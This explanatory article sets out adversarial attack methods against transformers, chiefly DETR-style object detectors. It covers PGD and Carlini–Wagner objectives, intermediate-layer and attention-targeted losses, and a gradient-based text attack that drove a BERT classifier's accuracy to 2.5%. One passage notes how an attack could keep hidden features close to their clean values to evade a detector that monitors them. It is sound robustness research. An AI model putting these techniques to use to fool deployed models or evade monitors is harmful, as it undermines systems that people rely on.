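# Adversarial attacks on transformers using intermediate-layer losses

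## Adversarial examples and how a detection transformer works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. Most methods for finding adversarial examples use optimisation. The attacker defines a score, called the attack's loss, that grows as the model's answer gets worse, then adjusts the pixels to raise it. Attackers ordinarily compute this loss from the model's final output. But a transformer, the type of neural network behind most recent language systems and many vision systems, is a stack of similar layers, and an attacker with access to the network can also compute a loss from an intermediate layer. Researchers have tried such intermediate-layer losses on image classifiers and on object detectors of the DETR family, which draw labelled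 boxes around the things in a picture. It is not obvious that the extra losses should help, because the output depends on every layer beneath it, so an attack on the output already acts on all of them.

### What counts as a small change

A faint change to an image can have a large effect on a network's output because it alters every pixel at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear unit, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This rise grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 640 by 960 pixels has about 1.8 million of them. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If the weights are all about the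 same size, its typical effect is about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, more than a thousand times smaller for an image of that size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. A change of at most 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made one of their networks misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits.

The change to the image, $\delta$, is a list with one entry per pixel value. Two measures of its size are common in this field. The L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest absolute value of any entry. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 makes both norms 1, but a small change to every value can have a small L-infinity norm and a large L2 norm. For example, shifting all 1.8 million values by 8/255 gives an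 L-infinity norm of only 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 43.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) states the attacker's problem in its usual form, which is to maximise the model's loss over all perturbations $\delta$ in an allowed set. This is most often the set where $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), instead adds the size of the perturbation to the objective as a penalty. An attack that only maximises the loss is untargeted, since any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker steers the model towards a wrong answer chosen in advance. An object detector can be wrong in more ways than a classifier. It can miss an object, give it the wrong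 label, put its box in the wrong place, or report an object that is not there.

Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this access and instead builds the adversarial image on a surrogate, a model the attacker does have, hoping that the image will also fool the victim. This can work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, models with different architectures and different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. An attack that uses an intermediate-layer loss needs white-box access to either the victim or a surrogate.

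### One gradient step, or many

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel value increased. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget in one step, producing $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$. It takes little compute but is rather crude, because the gradient at the starting image may poorly predict the loss a full budget away.

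Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack of the field. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{t}$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's fixed weights, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\alpha$ is the step size. After each step, the projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ brings the image back into the allowed set around $x$. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each pixel's change to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen wrong answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. FGSM is the case of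 a single step with $\alpha = \epsilon$.

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical recent setting, with a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten steps from a random starting point. Ten steps are enough for any pixel to cross the whole allowed range, which is 16/255 wide, but the loss may still be rising after them. It is worth checking that the loss has stopped rising before calling an output-layer attack weak.

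Mądry and colleagues investigated whether PGD misses much stronger adversarial examples. On small images (handwritten digits and the ten-class CIFAR10 set), they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that it ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find points with much higher loss. If that also holds for detection transformers, an intermediate-layer loss has little room to beat a long-running PGD attack on the output, at least when success is measured by the output loss. But the conjecture rests on experiments with small classifiers and one fixed loss. A detector's loss is less smooth, and success in detection is measured by a score that an attacker cannot differentiate directly.

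### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each a vector of numbers. In a vision model, a token usually describes one patch or grid cell of the image. Each layer combines information from different tokens through an operation called attention, then processes each token separately.

In the formulation of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), three learned linear maps turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a raw score for how strongly the first should draw on the second. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ for the length of a key, the computation is

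$$Z = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV.$$

The entries of $Z$ are the attention logits. The softmax exponentiates each row and divides by the row's total, so the attention weights in each row of $A$ are positive and add up to 1. If a token has logits of 2, 0 and 0 for three tokens, its weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and its output is mostly the first token's value vector, with small contributions from the other two. Models run several such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer and combine the results.

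The layer adds this output to its input token instead of replacing it. This residual connection, followed by a rescaling step, carries the token's earlier content forward. A small network with its own residual connection then processes each token separately. Because of these residual connections, damage an attacker does in an early layer carries through to later layers, and gradients from the later layers have a short path back to the earlier ones.

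### From pixels to boxes

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first DETR, short for "detection transformer". Earlier object detectors proposed thousands of overlapping candidate boxes and then discarded near-duplicates with a hand-written rule called non-maximum suppression. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions in one pass and doesn't need this step.

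The same image of 640 by 960 pixels first goes through the backbone, a standard convolutional network (ResNet-50 in the basic model), which shrinks it by a factor of 32 in each direction to a grid of 20 by 30 cells. Each cell holds 2,048 numbers. A linear step cuts these to 256, and the model then unrolls the grid into 600 tokens and adds a code for each token's position.

The encoder comes next. It has six transformer layers, and in each layer every token can attend to every other, which gives 360,000 attention weights per head. In Carion and colleagues' visualisations, the last encoder layer already separates individual objects: the weights for a point on one animal concentrate on that animal and not on its neighbour. Removing the encoder lowered the model's average precision, the standard accuracy score, by 3.9 points.

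The decoder also has six layers and starts from 100 object queries. These are learned vectors, the same for every image, and each becomes a slot for one possible detection. Object queries are tokens, distinct from the queries inside attention, which are computed from them. In every decoder layer, the 100 slots first exchange information with each other, which lets the model avoid reporting the same object twice. They then take in information from the encoder's 600 output tokens through cross-attention. After the last layer, two small networks called prediction heads process each slot. The class head gives probabilities over the object categories plus a "no object" option. The box head gives four numbers between 0 and 1 for a box's centre coordinates, width and height.

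### Matching predictions to objects

Training needs a way to score 100 unordered predictions against, say, a dog and a bicycle. DETR pads the list of real objects with 98 entries of "no object" and looks for the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost, where a pair is cheap if the prediction gives the object's class a high probability and puts the box close to the right place. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing exactly. Then the loss applies to the matched pairs:

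$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big[-\log \hat p_{i}(c_i) + \mathbb{1}_{\{c_i \neq \varnothing\}}\big(5\,\|b_i-\hat b_i\|_1 + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GIoU}}(b_i,\hat b_i)\big)\Big].$$

In this formula, $c_i$ and $b_i$ are the true class and box of entry $i$, while $\hat p_i$ and $\hat b_i$ belong to the prediction paired with it. The first term is the class cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the right class a high probability. In practice, Carion and colleagues divide this term by ten for the "no object" entries, which would otherwise outweigh the real ones. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ sets the two box terms to zero for the "no object" entries. The L1 term adds up the absolute errors in the four box numbers. It treats a given error the same on a tiny box as on a huge one, so the formula also includes the last term, which does not depend on scale.

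That last term builds on intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Plain IoU is no guide once the boxes are apart, because it stays at 0 however far apart they are. Generalised IoU repairs this with $C$, the smallest box that encloses both, as in the definition given by *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023):

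$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GIoU}} = 1 - \mathrm{IoU} + \frac{\text{area of } C \text{ outside both boxes}}{\text{area of } C}.$$

Two 10-by-10 boxes side by side with a gap of 10 between them have an IoU of 0 and an enclosing box of 30 by 10, a third of it empty, so the loss is 1.33. Slide one box until it covers half of the other and the loss falls to 0.67. (The appendix to the DETR paper describes $C$ as the "largest" such box, evidently a slip.)

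An attacker can use the same loss but change the image to increase it. The box terms are bounded, since the generalised IoU loss stays below 2 and the coordinates stay between 0 and 1, but the cross-entropy can grow without limit. Loss weights that suit training therefore may not suit an attack. If the attacker recomputes the pairing at each step, a small change to the image can also switch which slot is paired with the dog, and the gradient then changes abruptly.

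### A loss at every decoder layer

Each of DETR's six decoder layers outputs 100 vectors of the same form, so nothing stops the class and box heads from reading the slots early. During training Carion and colleagues do exactly this. They attach the heads after every decoder layer, match the resulting predictions to the real objects, and add up the six losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathcal{L}^{(k)}.$$

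The heads share their weights across layers. The five extra terms are the auxiliary decoder losses, which Carion and colleagues found mainly helped the model predict the correct number of objects of each class. These losses also train every layer to produce usable detections. Average precision rises by 8.2 points from the first decoder layer to the last, where it reaches 42, so the first layer is already a passable detector. It typically errs by reporting the same object several times.

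The designers of a detection transformer have already defined a loss at each decoder layer and trained the heads that make predictions there, so an attacker can use those losses instead of inventing an objective inside the network. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) built an attack on these losses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*.

It is less clear that raising $\mathcal{L}^{(2)}$ is a good way to ruin the final output, because every later decoder layer attends to the encoder's tokens again and can in principle correct the second layer's errors. However, all six losses depend on the image through the same backbone and encoder, so a pixel change that corrupts the encoder's tokens corrupts them for every decoder layer. The auxiliary losses might therefore provide extra evidence about which way to change the pixels, which would be useful where the last layer's gradient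 is noisy and redundant where it is not.

### Deformable attention

Attention in which every token draws on every other, as in DETR's encoder, is called dense, and its cost grows with the square of the number of tokens. This kept DETR to a coarse grid, on which small objects are hard to find. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, replaced it with deformable attention. Each token has a reference point in the image, and in each head it reads the feature map at only $K$ places near that point:

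$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk}\, x(p_q + \Delta p_{qk}), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{qk} = 1.$$

Here $p_q$ is the reference point of token $q$, the $\Delta p_{qk}$ are offsets from it, $x(\cdot)$ is the feature map read at a given position, and the $A_{qk}$ are the weights. The formula leaves out the learned matrices that each head applies. Zhu and colleagues use four points on each of four feature maps of different resolution. For the 640-by-960 image, those maps hold 12,750 tokens in total. Dense attention would need about 163 million weights per head in each layer, compared with 204,000 for deformable attention.

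Deformable attention also computes its weights differently. In dense attention, the weights depend on how one token's query compares with another token's key. Deformable attention has no keys, and a linear map of the token's own features produces both the offsets and the weights. An attack defined on query–key scores therefore cannot be applied to deformable attention unless it is redefined on the sampled weights or the offsets. Only the encoder's attention and the decoder's cross-attention are deformable. The object queries still use dense attention to exchange information with each other.

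*DINO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the design and is the usual example of a deformable detector in attack research. It is unrelated to the self-supervised training method of the same name. DINO has 900 queries and takes their starting boxes from the highest-scoring encoder tokens instead of learning them once for all images. For classification, it replaces cross-entropy with focal loss, a variant that gives less weight to cases the model already gets right. It keeps DETR's loss after each decoder layer and adds another where it selects the starting boxes, which gives an attacker a ready-made objective even before the decoder begins.

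Intermediate-layer losses could help an attack on deformable models for a reason that does not apply to the original DETR. In the refined version of Deformable DETR, each decoder layer corrects the box from the layer before. To keep training stable, Zhu and colleagues block the gradient from flowing back through that earlier box. Zhang and colleagues relax the block so that a layer's box loss also reaches the correction made one layer earlier. If an attacker differentiates either model as written, the gradient of the final box loss still flows back through the tokens, but part of its path through the earlier boxes is missing. The auxiliary losses supply gradients for those boxes directly. A white-box attacker could also remove the block.

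### Scoring a detector

Papers in this area report the damage from an attack as a drop in average precision (AP), nearly always on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (2023) gives the usual rule: a predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU with a real object's box exceeds a threshold. Each real object can be matched to only one correct prediction.

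Suppose a test set contains four cars and the model outputs five boxes labelled "car". Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. After two boxes, the precision (the share of boxes that are right) is 1 and the recall (the share of cars found) is 0.5. After four boxes, both are 0.75, and recall stays there because the model never finds the last car. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each level of recall is the highest the model achieves at that level or beyond. Here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

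The main COCO metric averages this over all categories and over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. *Alpha-IoU* (2021) writes the metric as mAP with the subscript 50:95. Papers usually report it out of 100 and use AP and mAP interchangeably. A box with an IoU of 0.62 passes at only three of the ten thresholds, so an attack can lower AP considerably by shifting boxes slightly, even if the model still finds every object and labels it correctly.

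Average recall (AR) is the share of real objects that the model finds when it may submit up to a fixed number of boxes per image (100 in Nazeri and colleagues' tests), averaged over the same thresholds and categories. It does not take confidence into account. In the car example, if an attack made one of the false boxes the most confident of the five, the ranking would become wrong, right, right, wrong, right. At that single threshold, AP would drop from 0.69 to 0.48, but recall would stay at 0.75 because three of the four cars would still have a box. An attack that hid one of those three would lower both.

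## How the attack objective is extended to inner layers

Attacks with an intermediate-layer loss usually add one or more terms to the objective of an ordinary output attack. The DETR attack by Nazeri and colleagues is a simple example, adding a third term to the two-term objective of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from a constrained problem. The attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes a classifier give the image $x+\delta$ a chosen wrong label $t$, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Gradient methods cope badly with the condition on the label, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a function $f$ that is zero or less exactly when the label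 is $t$, and added it to the objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad\text{with } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The first part is the distortion penalty, and the constant $c$ sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a given decrease in $f$.

They compared seven versions of $f$. The one they settled on uses the logits $Z_i$, the raw class scores that the softmax turns into probabilities:

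$$f_t(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

This is the targeted margin loss. It is positive while some other class scores higher than $t$, and it reaches zero when they tie. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far $t$ must lead before the loss stops falling. With $\kappa = 0$ it stops at a tie, and with $\kappa = 5$ it stops when $t$ leads by 5. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen target classes, using the margin between logits produced an adversarial example for all 1,000 test instances, while using the margin between probabilities worked for only 44%.

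For an untargeted attack, which only has to bring down the true class $y$, the two scores swap signs:

$$f_y(x') = \max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The sign of this objective is easy to get wrong. The attack of Nazeri and colleagues is untargeted, but their paper gives the targeted formula with the true label in place of $t$. Minimising that would make the model more confident in the right answer. Their attack lowers average precision, so their code presumably uses the opposite sign.

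To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner wrote the altered image as $x+\delta = \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimised over $w$. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a valid image, and the attacker can use any standard optimiser without clipping. They used Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes. Clipping the pixels instead changed the results only modestly for the better versions of $f$.

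The squared L2 norm suits this objective better than the L-infinity norm. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest entry of $\delta$, so its gradient does not shrink other entries, even those almost as large. When Carlini and Wagner tried it as a penalty, the optimiser alternated between two poor solutions. Their L-infinity attack instead penalises every entry above a threshold and lowers the threshold in stages.

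### Choosing the constant

Suppose the true class leads by 2 on the clean image, $\kappa$ is 0, and the smallest successful change has a squared L2 norm of 1.5. The objective is $2c$ for the unchanged image and 1.5 for the changed one, so making the change lowers the objective only when $c$ exceeds 0.75.

That is necessary but may not be enough, because the optimiser can stop partway. Let $s$ be the fraction of the way from the clean image to the successful one, and suppose the lead shrinks in proportion to $s$. This is a fair approximation, as Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along such lines. The objective is then $1.5s^2 + 2c(1-s)$, which is smallest at $s = 2c/3$. With $c = 0.75$ the optimiser stops halfway, leaving a distorted image that the model still classifies correctly. It reaches the successful image only once $c$ rises to $1.5$.

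If $c$ is too large, the attack succeeds, but the early steps mostly reduce $f$ and do little to limit distortion, so gradient descent may end at a more visible change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that on handwritten digits the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, where distortion grew as $c$ increased. They therefore searched for the smallest $c$ that works. In 70% of cases, this gave a distortion within 5% of the lowest they found at any $c$.

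The library in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) searches for $c$ by doubling it until the attack succeeds, then bisecting, and keeps the least distorted success. Each value of $c$ needs a full optimisation. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the attack is often much slower than others for this reason, and users can fix $c$ to save time. Bisection works because raising $c$ never increases $f$ if each optimisation reaches the exact minimum, but an attack with several weights has no single constant to bisect.

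### What an added term does to the objective

With intermediate-layer losses, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, g_k(x+\delta),$$

where $g_k$ depends on layer $k$ and falls as that layer's contents become more corrupted, and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. A PGD attack uses the same objective without the distortion penalty.

The margin loss has a floor, but most inner-layer terms either have none or reach theirs much later. In the penalty form, adding such a term can push the attack further than it needs to go. In the example above with $c = 1.5$, suppose the attacker adds a term that falls by 6 for each unit of $s$. The new minimum is at $s = 2$, twice as far as necessary. Distortion rises from 1.5 to 6, and all of the increase comes after the label has changed. A fair test of an added term therefore has to compare attacks at equal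 distortion, or at least report the distortion of each.

### Prediction heads the model already has

Nazeri and colleagues build their inner-layer terms from the box parts of DETR's auxiliary decoder losses. They minimise

$$\omega_1\|\delta\|_2^2 + \omega_2\, c f - \omega_3 \sum_k \mathcal{L}_{1}^{(k)} - \omega_4 \sum_k \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GIoU}}^{(k)},$$

where the sums cover the final output and the intermediate decoder layers. The box losses have minus signs because the attacker wants them large. They set the four weights by grid search. In this objective the margin loss $f$ uses only the final output, so the earlier layers contribute only box errors. Their class losses come in just once, in a single gradient step that the attack takes before the main optimisation.

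A high loss from the head at layer $k$ means that the detections the model would output at that layer are wrong.

### Heads the attacker trains

An ordinary image classifier has a prediction head only at the end. The attacker can train others. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, did this for convolutional classifiers, and the same construction works for any stack of layers. They freeze the victim model and, for a hidden layer $l$, average its features over the image and train a linear map from the averages to the classes. The result is a set of hidden logits $z_l$ to go with the model's own $z_{\text{out}}$. The attack then maximises the cross-entropy of a mixture of the two,

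$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\!\left(\beta\,\frac{z_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{z_l}{\sigma_l},\; y\right),$$

where each $\sigma$ is the true class's lead over its best rival in that set of logits. Dividing by it makes both leads equal to 1, so the hidden head cannot dominate just because its logits are larger. Once the hidden head misclassifies the image, the attack sets $\beta$ to 1 and uses only the real output. It stops when the output is wrong too.

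*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reported that hidden layers can remain highly vulnerable even in models trained to resist attacks. But a head trained separately on a hidden layer may recognise a ship from features that the model's later layers ignore, in which case fooling the head does not change the model's prediction. This is less of a concern for DETR's heads because Carion and colleagues trained them jointly with the decoder.

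### Distance and direction in feature space

A third family needs no heads at all. Write $\phi_k(x)$ for the features at layer $k$. The attacker picks a guide image $x_g$ of a different class and solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad\text{with } \|x'-x\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

Sabour and colleagues proposed this attack, and *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives it in this form. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that it requires a guide image and a choice of layer but no target label. The survey also reports that when Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the hidden features of the altered images, the reconstructions resembled the guide images. So a change within a small pixel limit can move hidden features most of the way to those of another picture. The attack in *LOTS about Attacking Deep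 Features* (2016) can target any feature vector, and it stops when the features are close enough to the target or the network gives the desired label.

An untargeted version maximises the squared distance from the clean features, $\|\phi_k(x+\delta) - \phi_k(x)\|_2^2$. This distance is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$, so its gradient there is zero and the attack needs a random start or another loss to move away from the clean image.

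The attacker can avoid this by choosing a direction $v$ in feature space and maximising the inner product

$$\big\langle \phi_k(x+\delta) - \phi_k(x),\; v \big\rangle,$$

which generally has a nonzero gradient from the first step. A natural choice for $v$ is the feature change that an earlier output attack produced. Attacks of this type matter mostly for transfer to unseen models.

### A target for attention

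Attention gives a transformer attacker something more specific to aim at. Jayasundara and colleagues take the tokens inside the boxes that the model detects on the clean image, a set $\mathcal{O}$, and choose a corrupted row of attention logits $Z^{\star}$ for each. They then minimise the mean squared distance to these rows,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \operatorname{mean}_{h,\,t,\,s}\Big[\big(Z^{h}_{ts}(x+\delta) - Z^{\star h}_{ts}\big)^2\Big],$$

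where the mean runs over the heads $h$ of one encoder layer, the tokens $t$ in $\mathcal{O}$, and every token $s$ that they can attend to. They compute $Z^{\star}$ once, from the clean image, by one of four rules. The table applies each rule to a row with only three logits.

| Rule | Logits | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean row | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Dispersion: set all logits to zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
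| Re-ranking: subtract each logit from the largest | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| Permutation: shuffle (one possible result) | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |
| Peak-suppression: move the peak to the lowest place and flatten the rest | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 |

Jayasundara and colleagues use this loss alone, but an attacker could also combine it with an output loss. For deformable attention, their method applies the same rules to the few points sampled for each token.

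The squared distance measures corrupted attention imperfectly. Adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so logits of 5, 5 and 5 spread attention as evenly as 0, 0 and 0. But the dispersion loss is 25 for the first row and 0 for the second, so the attack may use some of its perturbation budget to remove a difference that has no effect on attention.

### Hidden features as a measure of distortion

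All the terms so far reward a change in the hidden features, but an attack can also penalise such a change. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) does this because pixel norms have no good counterpart in text. For example, adding the single word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Text also has no small steps for a gradient method to take. Guo and colleagues get round this by optimising a table of probabilities, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The model receives a weighted average of the fragments' vectors, which varies smoothly with the table. After the optimisation, they draw actual texts from the probabilities until one fools the model. Their objective is

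$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{margin}}\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL} + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - R), \qquad R = \sum_i w_i \max_j v_i^{\top} v'_j.$$

The margin loss is the untargeted one, shifted so that its minimum is zero. NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the altered text under a language model, and it is high for ungrammatical text. In the similarity score $R$, the vectors $v_i$ and $v'_j$ are contextual embeddings, the hidden features that a transformer language model computes for the tokens of the original and altered texts. Each original token contributes its similarity to the closest token in the altered text, weighted by $w_i$, which is larger for rare words.

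With this objective, Guo and colleagues cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%, while a separate measure of sentence similarity stayed at 0.82 out of 1. The result shows that an attacker can hold one transformer's features fairly close to their original values and still succeed. That transformer, the language model that supplies the embeddings, may or may not be the victim, so the result does not show that the victim's own features stayed close. An attacker on images would have a reason to do the same if a detector monitored hidden features for adversarial inputs. The feature-distance term would then need the opposite sign from the one in feature-distance attacks.

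### Saturated outputs

The most common theoretical argument for going beyond the plain output loss concerns saturation. For a classifier that gives the true class probability $p_y$, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy as

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_{i} a_i\,\nabla_x z_i, \qquad a_y = p_y - 1, \qquad a_i = p_i \ \text{ for every rival } i.$$

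If $p_y$ is 0.9999, the coefficient on the true class has magnitude 0.0001, and the coefficients on all the rivals sum to 0.0001. Both values would be 5,000 times larger at $p_y = 0.5$. The margin loss has coefficients of 1 and −1 in both cases.

Small gradients near the clean image are a serious problem for an attack with a distortion penalty. For their cross-entropy objective, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly 500,000. If the constant $c$ that multiplies the objective is large enough to start the attack, it is far too large by the end. The small gradients also explain why their attack failed so often with a margin between probabilities but never with a margin between logits.

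Small gradients affect PGD less because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and multiplying the whole gradient by 0.0001 changes no signs. They become a problem only when numbers are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate when this happens. In standard software, the true class's coefficient becomes exactly zero once the class's lead over all its rivals combined exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 5.5 in the 16-bit bfloat16 format. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a lead of 9.2, so the coefficient is zero in bfloat16 but not in 32-bit arithmetic. The rivals' coefficients stay nonzero up to a lead of about 88. Between these thresholds, the attack has a gradient for raising the rivals but none for lowering the true class. Barron and colleagues also give a version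 of the loss without this problem.

Some defended models do reach this regime. Croce and Hein found that the gradient of one such CIFAR10 classifier was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work again. Defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, had the same weakness. It enlarged a network's logits about a hundredfold, so the gradients rounded to zero even though adversarial examples still existed.

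All of these remedies act on the output. Across 43 defended models, Croce and Hein's best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the margin loss, and 50.5% with their own loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. But on individual models, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than their loss and never more than 5 points better. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the true class's lead and multiply them by a chosen factor. With a factor of 1, the true class's probability can never exceed 0.73, so the loss cannot saturate. They derive a better factor by analyzing rounding errors, and report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, the margin loss or Croce and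 Hein's loss.

Saturation is therefore a good reason to replace plain cross-entropy, but a weak reason to add a loss on inner layers. If an attack with an inner-layer term beats PGD on cross-entropy, a better output loss might have produced the same gain. *LAFEAT* makes both changes by rescaling its logits by their margins and adding a classification head on a hidden layer.

An intermediate-layer loss can also saturate. A cross-entropy loss at an earlier prediction head follows the same formula, so it avoids saturation only if that head is less certain than the last. Attention has its own softmax, and when an attention weight is 0.9999, its derivative with respect to its own logit is again about 0.0001. Jayasundara and colleagues tested the effect of this softmax on DETR by applying their dispersion target to either the attention logits or the attention weights. The attack on logits reduced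 average precision from 42.1 to 0.97, while the attack on weights reduced it to 7.96. Both losses come from the same layer, so depth does not explain the difference.

### A shorter path for the gradient

Backpropagation computes the gradient of the output loss by multiplying the derivatives of every layer between the output and the pixels. For an intermediate-layer loss, it leaves out the derivatives of the layers above that loss. If each layer halved the gradient, a loss six layers earlier would give a gradient 64 times larger.

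The shorter gradient path is less of an advantage in a transformer because, with residual connections, the gradient doesn't necessarily shrink at every layer. PGD also doesn't use the gradient's overall size. A loss at DETR's second decoder layer skips only four layers, and its gradient must still pass through two decoder layers, the whole encoder and the backbone. A loss in the encoder skips more layers.

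An inner-layer loss has fewer layers between it and the pixels, so its gradient may stay accurate over a longer distance. Each layer adds nonlinearity to the relation between pixels and output, so the output gradient at one image may poorly predict the output a full step away. An inner loss might therefore allow larger useful steps. This is plausible, but it depends on the model, and no general theorem guarantees it.

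### Features that change without consequence

Changing an inner layer's features helps the attacker only if the change affects the model's output. Suppose a layer has two features with values (3, 0) on the clean image, and later layers use only the first, giving the correct label whenever it is above 1. Moving the features to (3, 4) changes them by a squared distance of 16 but doesn't change the label. Moving them to (0.5, 0) changes them by 6.25 and causes an error. A loss that rewards distance from the clean features therefore scores the harmless change higher than the successful one.

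In real networks, the output is almost insensitive to some directions in feature space, so an attack that maximizes the distance between clean and attacked features can change them greatly with little effect on the output. Pushing the features in a chosen direction reduces this problem, provided that the direction comes from a change that made the model's output wrong. Computing the loss through prediction heads also reduces it, because the heads respond only to features that bear on the label or the box. The effect of attacking attention is harder to judge. A corrupted attention row mixes the wrong tokens into an object's features, but the residual connection still carries the token's earlier content past the attention layer.

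### Gradients that conflict

Even when an inner-layer loss is relevant, its gradient can oppose that of the output loss. Take an image with two pixels, and let both losses be ones that the attacker wants to raise. The output gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the inner gradient is $(-0.8, 0.6)$. With weight $\lambda$ on the inner loss, the attack steps along

$$(1,0) + \lambda\,(-0.8,\, 0.6) = (1-0.8\lambda,\; 0.6\lambda).$$

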